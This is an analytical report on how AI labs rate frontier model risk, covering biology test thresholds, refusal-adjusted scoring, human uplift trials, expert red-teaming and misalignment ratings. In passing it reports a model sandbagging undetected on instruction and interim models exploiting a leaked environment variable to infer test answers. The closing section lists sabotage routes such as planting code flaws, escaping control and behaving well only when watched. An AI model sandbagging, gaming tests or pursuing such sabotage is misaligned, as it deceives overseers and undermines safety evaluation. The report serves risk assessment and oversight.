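Each of these steps involves judgement. The threat model may rest on little data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* bases its weapons scenarios on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and staff judgement, and calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain". The 80th percentile is a convention, since nothing in the threat model implies that a novice becomes dangerous once the AI advising them outscores four in five experts. With only 12 experts, the score at that percentile depends on two or three people. The test also compares the model with experts, while the written threshold concerns what a novice could achieve with the model's help.

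### Astra's High rating in biology

OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The refusal-adjusted score in the table counts every question that Astra declined as a correct answer.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
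| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Each of SecureBio's virology questions describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model must select exactly the true ones. A random guess has a one in 16 chance of success with four statements and about one in 1,000 with ten. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged only 22.1%, so Astra's score was about two and a half times theirs.

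ProtocolQA is the only one of the four that Astra failed, which is a little surprising. It uses well-known published procedures with glaring errors, while TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures with subtler ones. Astra did score lower on ProtocolQA, but the larger difference is in the experts' results. The 80th-percentile expert scored 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, so Astra had a much higher mark to beat. (Different experts took the two tests, which may explain part of the gap.)

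#### How refusals turn 63% into 90%

The result of the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI wrote the 60 multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published them. They cover all five stages of creating a biological threat and ask about things people normally learn from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. The 80% threshold comes from scoring the experts' most common answer to each question. This differs from the 80th percentile of individual experts, because a group's pooled answer is often better than a typical member's.

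Astra's percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 questions that it refused or answered only in safe, general terms, and 6 wrong answers. It needed 48 correct answers to reach 80%, so the verdict turns on whether it could have answered 10 of the 16 it declined:

- If it knew all 16, it would score 54 out of 60, or 90%. This is OpenAI's adjusted score.
- If it did as well on them as on the 44 questions it answered, it would get about 14 right and score about 86%.
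- If it could only guess among the four choices, it would get about 4 right and score 70%.

The conclusion that Astra was probably above the threshold holds only if the questions it declined were not much harder for it than the ones it answered. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions could easily end up refusing ones that differ from the rest in difficulty as well as subject.

OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, which helps avoid underestimating a model. But the score rises whenever a model refuses more often, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to the increase in refusals, not to greater knowledge of biology.

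An adjusted score, which counts every refusal in the model's favour, is most useful when it is low. Astra stayed below the ProtocolQA threshold even after this adjustment, so refusals can't explain that failure. It passed the virology test and TroubleshootingBench without any adjustment. The tacit-knowledge result is the only one that depends on how refusals are counted.

There are other ways to deal with refusals. SecureBio, which ran its own tests on Astra before release, leaves refused questions out of the calculation. On the tacit-knowledge test, that would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI could also run the test on a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it has trained to answer almost everything. This would replace an assumption about 16 questions with actual answers. OpenAI used this version for its more advanced biology tests.

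#### From three passes to a category

OpenAI counted three passes out of four and concluded that it should treat Astra as High. It gives no formula for combining the tests, and also considered red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer distinguishes one capable model from another. It may retire both, which would leave one pass and one failure. These results would be weak evidence that Astra had definitely crossed the threshold, but they are good grounds for a precautionary rating, because one failed test is little assurance about a model that far outscores virologists at troubleshooting virology experiments.

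### Why OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. For this threshold, OpenAI used four prediction tasks as proxies for the ability to design something new.

| What Astra had to predict | How OpenAI scored it | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
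|---|---|---|---|
| Which altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would package well | Rank correlation (1 is a perfect ordering) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes to the human protein SHP2 would affect its function | R², the share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which of 35 mammalian receptors would let three bat coronaviruses into a cell | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
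| Which mutations would appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolved together | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Three of these tests are new and use unpublished laboratory results, so Astra could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI ran those three on both Astra and a helpful-only version of it, and reported both sets of results. If the score in the last row is an average in natural logarithms, as is usual, the gap of 3.18 means that Astra assigned the mutations that occurred, on average, about one twenty-fourth of the required probability (e^3.18 ≈ 24).

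Astra was well below the threshold on three of the tests and fairly close on the AAV test. It also showed little sign of rapid improvement. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529 on the AAV test, 0.43 on the coronavirus test and 0.30 on SHP2.

The Critical thresholds have a much weaker basis than those for High. OpenAI set most of the High thresholds by watching experts take the tests. For the three new Critical tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts about which scores would be worrying. It also used a statistical baseline for the test on evolution. It called setting each of the three thresholds "difficult". For the AAV test, it took advice from inside and outside the company. Astra, and Sol before it, would have crossed an AAV threshold of 0.50.

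#### Does failing a proxy show inability?

Failing a proxy task shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if any model with that ability would pass. OpenAI makes a reasonable case that the SHP2 task meets this condition. The model receives about half of the measurements for a well-studied protein and has to predict the rest. That is a much narrower problem than designing something new, so a model that struggles with it probably has limited ability to design.

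Designers don't have to predict everything in advance, because a laboratory can make many variants, test them and keep the ones that work. OpenAI says it uses the AAV and SHP2 tests because good predictions "could reduce trial and error". A low score therefore suggests that Astra would not save an expert much trial and error. Astra might still give the expert valuable help with choosing an approach or rescuing a failed experiment, and it is good at troubleshooting.

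All four tests also concern the same bottleneck, novel design. It is one of five that OpenAI listed after a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. The others are creative ideation, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. If every route to a catastrophe required new designs, a model's failure at design would be enough to rule out Critical. This argument applies less clearly to the second part of the threshold, because a model that ran the whole engineering cycle by itself might depend more on automation.

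SecureBio's results are another reason for caution. When it tested how well Astra could rebuild biological AI models from their published descriptions, the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. The Astra versions were also the first models SecureBio had tested to produce designable proteins within the limits of its design task. On a test about human pathogens, however, Astra scored about the same as Sol (65.9% and 66.5%).

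The evidence gives no sign that Astra has reached Critical and makes that less likely. But Astra's failure on all four tests is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the tests share the same assumption about what a dangerous model would be able to do. OpenAI expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more.

### How close "below High" can be

OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's most informative test for this category consists of 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Some of the tasks test whether the model can rediscover misbehaviour in an AI system without a hint about what to look for.

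Astra scored 78.05% (32 out of 41). OpenAI reports that this is below its indicative threshold for High, but its written account doesn't give the threshold. Astra would have needed to fix one more bug to pass a threshold of 80%, or five more to pass one of 90%.

Forty-one bugs are a small sample of all the bugs that OpenAI's researchers meet, and a different 41 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error, a measure of this chance variation, is

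√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.78 × 0.22/41) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives a range of about 63% to 88%. Astra's true success rate on bugs like these could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

If OpenAI's threshold is 90%, the test gives good evidence that Astra is below it, but if the threshold is 80% or 85%, the result is inconclusive. A model that could fix 85% of such bugs would still score 32 or lower about 15% of the time. OpenAI would need about four times as many bugs to halve the width of the interval, and it has a limited number that took researchers days to solve.

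A company that wanted to rule out High could require the top of the interval, and not just the score, to be below the threshold. Astra's result on ProtocolQA, the biology test it failed, would not meet this requirement. Its refusal-adjusted score was 45.37%, but the interval of about 36% to 55% just includes the threshold of 54%.

The interval accounts for chance in which bugs were in the test, but not for uncertainty about whether debugging is a good proxy for speeding up research. OpenAI chose debugging because it expects models to improve early at tasks that require a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. If that is right, a model still below the threshold for debugging is unlikely to be above it for research as a whole. The argument would fail if models became good at some other part of research first.

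OpenAI has four other tests in this category, and it doesn't compare any of them with a threshold for High in its written account. In one, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model on a single processor. The score is the percentage of the original training time saved, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI points out that the test doesn't show that a model can run training at the scale of OpenAI's largest models.

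Google relies more on direct observation of its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers its newest model, reports that AI has not significantly accelerated research from end to end and that people remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated. This evidence is closer to what the written threshold describes than a debugging score is, but it arrives later, because a speed-up has to happen before anyone can observe it.

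### Faults that make a score misleading

Some faults make a model look more capable than it is, which can lead to an unnecessarily high rating. Faults that hide an ability are more worrying when a company wants to justify a low rating.

#### Inflated scores

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the answers, or something close to them, during training. In ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest level of effort. For one task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a flaw from 2023, and it failed to produce an attack with it. Astra then took control of the program using a different, published flaw from 2024 that it recalled, so its success depended partly on memory. OpenAI built a second version that uses only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra also did much better than Sol on that version.

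A test can also reveal part of its own answer. In a biology test that OpenAI has now retired, the model received five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target. Exactly one did in each case, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from an environment variable, a setting on the computer running the test, whose name included "single_true".

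The leak could have raised scores substantially. Five proteins can form 32 possible sets, so if an answer must match the right set exactly, a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time. A model that used the leak to guess only single proteins would succeed 20% of the time without any knowledge of biology, and OpenAI's threshold was 30%. Astra scored zero, so the leak did not inflate its result. But Sol had scored 7.6%, and Astra is generally the stronger model, so its lower score is another reason to doubt the test.

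Automated grading creates a similar problem. In another retired test, models designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to certain proteins, and a separate AI model judged the designs. OpenAI worried that better models might earn higher scores by learning to imitate the judge's mistakes. It now prefers tests with laboratory measurements.

#### Hidden ability

Refusals are the most visible reason a test misses an ability, but tight limits on time or tokens (the small units in which models produce text) can have the same effect. Tests usually limit how much of one or the other a model may use. OpenAI cut the time limit from ten hours to five for its test of improving an existing language model. A model that needed seven hours to find a good solution would get little or no credit for it. In one cybersecurity exercise, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser, so it would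 have failed under a one-day limit.

Extra computing power can matter most when a model is near a threshold. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it also ran its biology tests on a version of the model that works on a problem in parallel. It did so because the standard version was near the High threshold and parallel work can improve some scores.

Faulty tests can hold scores down too. OpenAI dropped one set of AI research questions after a review found that some were impossible to solve under the test conditions. It also found that the public grader for a cybersecurity test could not always trace an attack to the right flaw, which artificially limited scores.

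#### Saturation

Ceilings like these help explain why a test can saturate at scores well below 100%. If a quarter of the questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers, the best models may all stop at around 75%.

A saturated test can still support a High rating, but it can't show whether the next model is only slightly stronger than the last or close to Critical. For this reason, OpenAI has retired both tests it used for High capability in cybersecurity, along with a test of AI research. Each replacement needs a new threshold, and nobody can compare its first results with those of models that took only the old test.

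#### Why a test score is a lower bound

OpenAI's scores are a lower bound on ability, partly because a model could be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In one set of the company's tests, Astra did this undetected when instructed to.

The refusal-adjusted score, which OpenAI describes as an upper bound, is the most that Astra could have achieved on those questions, in that test, if it had not refused. The scores are still a lower bound on what Astra could achieve for someone who used it differently, so even the adjusted score can underestimate the model.

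### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

If tests can miss abilities, a company can compensate by setting its warning line below the level that worries it, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. The idea dates from the first version of its framework, in which the company planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model crossed a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024).

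The right distance between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on how fast models improve between full assessments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 80 corresponds to the critical level and that models gain at most 10 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 70 is then low enough, because a model that scores below 70 can't reach 80 before the next assessment. If models start gaining up to 20 points, the company has to lower the threshold to 60 or test twice as often. The threshold should be lower still to allow for errors in the test. Google DeepMind's framework provides for both lowering the threshold and testing more often if the "safety buffer" becomes too small.

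When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and what risk it poses, with help from outside experts if necessary. They then write a response plan, which usually involves adding safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold.

Raising the line is sensible if the original was too low, since repeated false alarms would waste effort. But a company may also be tempted to raise it every time a model reaches it, which would soon leave no buffer. Outsiders can tell whether a change is justified only if the company explains it.

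Gemini 3.1 Pro falls between the two lines. Google released it in February 2026 as its most advanced model for complex tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). ConductAtlas, a service that tracks AI companies' terms, reports in its analysis of that document, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, and that Google kept its safeguards in place.

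An alert shows outsiders that a model is close enough to a dangerous level to need a closer look, which a rating of "below High" does not. It shows less about why the company then decided that the model had not reached that level. A test score can trigger the alert, but the final decision also depends on expert judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

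Google was more restrictive with its next major model. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the company initially offered Argon to a selected group of trusted cyber defenders. Limiting access lets a company keep a powerful model away from most potential attackers while it gathers more evidence.

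## Expert judgement and human trials in the biological weapons ratings

Anthropic's ratings for biological weapons now depend mainly on expert judgement of its models and on trials of how well people perform when they use them. Automated tests are cheaper and faster, but the company's models pass most of them, and passing does not establish how dangerous a model is.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) called this position a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 of its safety policy in February. Its models passed most of the biology knowledge tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence of high risk either.

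Most quick tests check for something an attacker's assistant would need, such as a knowledge of virology, but that would not be enough by itself. A model that fails is probably below the threshold. A model that passes might be on either side. Suppose that every dangerous model passes a certain quiz and that 10% of safe models do too. A pass would then raise a 20% chance of danger to 71%. Once models improve and 90% of the safe ones also pass, the same result raises it only to about 22%. (These numbers are invented.)

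Small differences between scores are also hard to interpret. In June 2026, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, just under Anthropic's mark of 0.80. The older Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned points, and it did not think the model had become less capable. Later that year, Anthropic updated its version of SecureBio's virology test, and the order of two models reversed. According to the system card for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one.

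Human trials measure something closer to what the written thresholds describe, but they are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. The company admitted that its uncertainty had weakened its case for action by governments and other developers.

### The precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4

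Anthropic first acted on this kind of uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had released all its earlier models under baseline protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. That threshold closely resembles today's CB-1, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

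Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous top model, had improved on some tasks related to weapons but was still far enough below the threshold for stronger protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that after that release, the company decided to protect its next, most advanced model more strongly, even if it had not yet found this necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults. That next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

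Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it did not conclude that the model had. It said that it might return to the baseline protections if further testing showed that they were enough. It did rule out the need for the next level up, ASL-4.

A month later, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) asked whether such tests measure an amateur's chance of developing a biological weapon. If they don't, Opus 4's high scores were poor evidence of danger, but low scores wouldn't have been good evidence of safety either. Because Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the lower rating, doubts about the tests favoured the stronger protections.

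Anthropic first took this step provisionally, but by June 2026 it was treating Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The company also gives less space to whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections are in place. This saves effort, but it gives Anthropic less reason to find out whether the model crossed the threshold.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

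The most direct evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

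Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They all received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

The tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed three of them: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

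| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Ratio 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Kept cells alive, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | Ratio 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The first row, the main outcome the researchers registered in advance, shows no significant difference. Its interval is very wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

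A result of "no significant difference" should change an assessor's estimate only a little. A trial like this would produce that result 64% of the time if there were a real doubling, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. An assessor who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should still give the doubling a chance of about 40% (64 / (64 + 95)).

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group took about six fewer days to succeed at keeping cells alive, and at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the other group. Pooling the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than the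 planned comparison.

#### Why good answers did not produce better results

AI helps novices far more when all the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well.

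Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference between results on computer tests and results in the laboratory. First, experts write the questions in most tests, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. Second, the participants may have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, which might have helped with problems they could see but not describe. However, people who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

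*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that assessments create a false sense of security when they assume that practical skill will remain a barrier however much AI models know. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. A single success is little evidence of how often such people fail, and chemistry differs from virology. The trial gives the argument some support, though. More than half of the internet-only group kept cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

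#### What the trial says about newer models

The participants used the leading models of mid-2025, including the Opus 4 series, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Opus 4.1 on day 35. The trial is therefore direct evidence on the question Anthropic left open when it released Opus 4. The results make it less likely that those models give novices a very large benefit, which gives some support to the lower rating, but they can't rule out a doubling.

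The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. If it had found a large benefit, that result would probably apply to them too, because a stronger model should help at least as much. A finding of little or no benefit may not apply, because a stronger model could help more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. On the other hand, the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder than the trial.

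### Who judged the Mythos models, and what they found

A study of novices can't settle whether a model meets CB-2, the threshold for models that could replace a world-leading specialist, so Anthropic turned to exercises with experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated the threshold's wording between its February and August risk reports.

#### Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable is open to the public and has filters for risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

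Several groups tested the model on biology and chemistry. Defence specialists from Anthropic and the consultancy Deloitte red-teamed it. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned catastrophic scenarios on paper. In another exercise, ten chemists worked alone, seven with the model and three with only the internet.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from a peaceful task. Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days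 without AI.

Anthropic took this result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that interpretation, but there were only six teams, and a generalist might have had a better AI expert as a partner. All the teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise didn't directly compare them with people working without it. The figure of 72.5 days reflects the graders' opinion, and their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 days.

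Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, for two main reasons. The model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement. It carried out plans despite having found flaws in them, and failed to see how small errors would add up over a long project. In the exercise with five teams, every plan still had critical gaps after reviewers had tested it.

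The company added two broader reasons that its tests had not measured. AI models tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and getting the best science out of them takes expertise in both the subject and the model. The second reason would be stronger for novices than for a well-funded team of the kind described in CB-2, which could hire people with both kinds of expertise, as Anthropic did for its own exercises.

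Anthropic called its verdict "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It put the remaining risk from novel weapons at "low, but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty.

#### Mythos 5.1

In September, Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, two of them specialists. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. A slightly better model should not have restored the specialists' advantage, so the change probably reflects how much results vary between such small exercises.

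Anthropic also published its experts' individual ratings of how much the model helped, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two of the three chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning it was about as useful as consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it a 0. The biologists' median was 2. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the score closest to the wording of CB-2.

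Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 still had both of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5, and had two more. Unlike its predecessor, it almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented what real papers had found. It also gave precise estimates that turned out to be guesses, and made plans that ignored limits on space or staff. Catching these mistakes takes expertise, which is a good reason to doubt that the model could replace an expert.

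The experts may have seen a weaker model than the final one. They generally used a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual refusals, and Anthropic suspects that the model's weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version. Because the low rating is based on those weaknesses, this would lead it to understate the threat. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its rating, but said the problem "modestly" reduced its confidence.

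#### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The exercises covered new subjects, rare earths in one and viruses that infect bacteria in the other, and each had 16 participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the main findings from the model's system card. A team of experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders thought the submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for submissions written with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

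These figures suggest that Mythos 5.2 is more useful than Opus 5.5, but they can't be compared with the 72.5 days for Mythos 5, which came from a different task. The participants' own views are also of limited help. In the two exercises, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants, respectively, said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. This shows that the model saved them a great deal of time, but a fast research assistant would do that too, without having the judgement of a world-leading specialist.

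The model's failures had become less obvious. It cited loosely relevant papers and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Some teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which could have lowered their results.

### Why Anthropic extended its protections anyway

A model that can't replace a scarce specialist could still make an attack more likely by helping a team that already has one. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up such teams and "materially increase their chances of success". It also thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Because the stakes were high and the judgement was close, Anthropic could justify more protection even though it believed the model had not crossed the threshold.

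Fable 5 therefore received additional filters that covered advanced biological research as well as known weapons. When a filter detected such work, the public apps passed the request to a less capable Opus model. Vetted researchers could apply to use Mythos instead. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Mythos 5.1. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Anthropic had recently expanded its programme for life scientists.

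The filters hindered legitimate users. Anthropic had prioritized catching as much as possible so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and it planned to make the filters more precise later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company reduced the number of biology blocks by about 85% to cut false alarms, while still barring work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that much of what the first filters blocked was ordinary biology.

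Filters also can't stop someone who steals the model's files. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, though it did not think such states were prioritizing this. Filters can also fail for more ordinary reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering.

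The extra protections did not apply to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers weaker than Mythos 5 despite their similar scores on the automated tests. Although neither model crossed the threshold, this uncertain comparison determined which biological work the public could do with Opus 5.

### Few experts and no outside check

The outside reviewers who agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 were still uneasy about how the company reached it. They pointed out that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Even if nine experts had rated the model independently and none had given it a 4, as many as 28% of similar experts might still give it a 4, at 95% confidence. The small number of experts is a bigger problem if the model's best abilities are limited to a few areas, as Anthropic suspects, because the panel may include nobody who works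 in them.

A larger panel would reduce the doubt but not remove it. The two chemists who gave the model a 3 and the one who gave it a 0 may have asked about different things or used it with different skill. If several experts rated the same written answers, Anthropic could see how much of the disagreement comes from the raters.

The reviewers' second concern was that one automated test, about designing RNA sequences, might have given the model too little computing power. People had two to three hours for the task. The model had two hours of computer time and a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at $50. Based on what skilled researchers earn, they estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

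Anthropic's results suggest that the limit matters. In another version of the test, Anthropic gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports on earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, though the reports may account for some of the improvement. A higher score would probably not have changed the rating, because Mythos 5.1 had already matched the best people on the standard test and Anthropic still rated it below CB-2 for its weak ideas and judgement.

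The third criticism is harder to answer. Anthropic let outside organisations examine a version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, such as those from autonomous behaviour, but it disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Independent experts graded the plans from the rice exercise, which an outside firm helped to run, but nobody outside Anthropic checked the step from all the evidence to "not crossed". That step involves the most judgement, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

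The reviewers cite SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report to show how an outside check could work. The assessor would see all the unpublished data behind the rating, ask the company follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. Much of the biological evidence is too dangerous to publish, so this may be the only way for outsiders to test the reasoning. Anthropic released three Mythos models between June and November, more often than it publishes risk reports, so the reviewers want an outside assessment for each major model.

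Mowshowitz also agrees with the CB-2 verdict, but doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden advance. He thinks Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by intuition, without saying what result would have led to the higher rating. Each model does slightly better than the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement is too small to matter. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back.

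Anthropic's own evidence makes this plausible. The low rating depends on a short list of weaknesses, and the company expects better prompts and software to ease some of them. Invented citations, which its experts had complained about in June, had almost disappeared by September. Weak ideas and gaps in knowledge have lasted longer, and Anthropic's testers did not remove them from Mythos 5.1 despite persistent effort. If someone found a remedy after release, an unchanged model would become more dangerous, and the next round of expert exercises might be months away.

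The extra filters partly answer Mowshowitz, because they already restrict the public version of the model in case the rating is wrong. They would do much less against someone who stole the model or a vetted user with bad intentions. For those cases, Anthropic would have to notice the change early, which would be easier if it repeated one fixed exercise with every model and set a warning level in advance.

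## Behavioural evidence behind low ratings for misalignment

A misalignment rating concerns harm that nobody asked an AI system to cause, whereas a biological weapons rating concerns what people could do with the system's help. A low misalignment rating can mean that the system lacks the ability or access to do damage, but it can also be a prediction that the system won't try.

Capability tests can't support a prediction that a system won't act in misaligned ways, so developers rely mainly on how the system has behaved. But a system that behaved well only when it expected to be watched could leave much the same record as one that always behaved well.

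### What the rating covers

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the danger sabotage, in which a model uses extensive access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic gives priority to cases in which sabotage would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. It lists eight ways this could happen: a model could hold back effort on safety research, actively undermine that research, plant flaws in code, plant flaws in the training data of future models, escape the company's control, run unnoticed inside the company, interfere with other AI developers, or interfere with governments.

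In February, the definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers a model called Claude Mythos Preview, excluded "honest mistakes" but still counted harm caused as a side effect of a misaligned action. The April rating therefore covers less than the February one, though both are "very low".

By August, Anthropic had a more precise definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Under this definition, misalignment is a property of a specific computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. A computation can meet this definition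 even if nobody can observe it, but most of the evidence is about the model's outputs.

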